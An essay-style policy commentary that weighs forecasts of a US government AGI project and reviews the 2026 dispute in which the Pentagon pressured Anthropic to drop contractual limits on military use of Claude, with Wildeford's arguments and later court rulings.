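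The workshop's participants disagreed a lot about the main question. The experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%, and the average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%. The organisers had counted how many of 35 past American innovations the government had led, and the share ranged from 23% for earlier AI systems to 78% for megaprojects. A statistical model that treated all five groups of innovations as equally relevant gave 59%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts after seeing the data, but most forecasts changed little.

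They were probably right to stay below 59%. Governments have often led huge projects because nobody else could pay for them, but that reason is much weaker here. Epoch AI calculates that the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today. Planned spending on OpenAI's Stargate data centre programme alone is over $500 billion in four years, according to CEPA, or about the same amount per year. Four participants also thought that AIR-10 might arrive before a slow-moving government could organise a project.

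Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the government to move much faster. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He thinks no startup can handle superintelligence, and that national security officials will step in once they see it coming. This is worth taking seriously because a company may struggle to protect its models from a foreign intelligence service.

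Aschenbrenner's prediction could come true without the workshop's event happening. "Some form" of project might include a close partnership in which a company still decides when to train, which the IAPS definition would exclude. He also gives a date by which the project would exist, while the workshop asked who would build the first AIR-10.

The IAPS report warns that overconfident predictions of a government project could become self-fulfilling. If Chinese leaders believe that an American project is certain, they have a reason to start their own, which American officials can then use to justify theirs. This is a sensible worry, but it applies to export controls too, because if the US restricts chips on the grounds that they will decide a contest over AGI, it also signals to China that there is a contest.

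### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Legal compulsion, the option that participants thought least likely, came up in a different form in February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 pm on Friday 27 February to let the military use its model Claude without the company's restrictions. He threatened to cancel its $200 million contract if it refused. He also threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would stop other defence contractors from doing business with it, and to use the Defense Production Act, a law for national emergencies, to force it to cooperate. Using the Act this way wouldn't have met the workshop's definition of legal compulsion, because Claude already existed.

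In "The Pentagon's War on Anthropic", published that day, Wildeford accepts the Pentagon's basic principle that suppliers shouldn't decide how the military uses their products. Raytheon doesn't choose the targets for its missiles, and if every supplier could veto particular uses, company boards would shape military policy. He also thinks the Pentagon had good reason to distrust Silicon Valley. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google left Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and military analysts lost tools they had been promised.

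Anthropic was still willing to work with the military. Claude was the only leading AI system known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the company had never objected to a particular operation. In the contract, it had ruled out two uses. One was mass domestic surveillance, because AI can combine scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of millions of people's lives, and the law doesn't yet account for this. The other was fully autonomous lethal weapons without human oversight, because current models make too many mistakes and adversaries can sabotage them. The Pentagon had accepted both limits before changing its mind.

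Wildeford argues that the two threats contradict each other. One implies that Anthropic is too dangerous for defence contractors to use, and the other that it is too important to be allowed to refuse. Hegseth could answer that depending on a supplier that might refuse is a risk, but that would be a reason to find a second supplier. It wouldn't explain why the government should both ban and demand a company's product.

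He also thinks the threats would deter other companies. If the Pentagon can agree to a supplier's terms and later punish the supplier for them, the safest choice is to stay off classified networks. OpenAI, Google and xAI had accepted "all lawful purposes", but none of them was running on those networks at the time, so agreeing had little effect on them.

Critics of Anthropic still have a good case, in one respect stronger than Wildeford's missile comparison suggests. Raytheon can't change a missile after delivering it, but an AI company keeps updating its model and may be able to change what it refuses to do. A commander needs to know that a tool will work tomorrow as it did today. Voters also can't remove Anthropic's board, as they can a government that misuses AI. The best reply is that Anthropic stated its limits openly before the Pentagon signed, and that the Pentagon could buy from someone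 else.

Wildeford thinks the Pentagon should drop both threats and end the contract if it dislikes the terms. He wants Congress to set reliability standards for military AI, require incident reports, oversee autonomous weapons, limit domestic surveillance using AI, and fund systems reliable enough for combat. The proposals for Congress are the most useful part of the post, because ending one contract would leave the next company facing the same dispute.

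The reader who had wanted a forecast suggested several outcomes to estimate probabilities for, including cancellation, the supply chain label and use of the Defense Production Act. Hegseth soon applied the label, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a label that the Pentagon had applied under a separate law. Wildeford had called the threats "likely illegal", and the California ruling gives him some support, but neither decision was final.

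Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act to deal with the issues behind the dispute. Another of Wildeford's readers blamed lobbying for the lack of binding law on military AI, and claimed that the number of organisations lobbying on AI rose from 6 in 2016 to over 450 in 2025.

It is unclear whether Wildeford's positions changed after he joined the AI Policy Network, since no later policy post has a firm date. The network's aim of preparing the country for superintelligence is broad enough to fit everything he had argued before. Support for the kind of halt whose downsides he warned about in 2025 would be a clearer sign of change.
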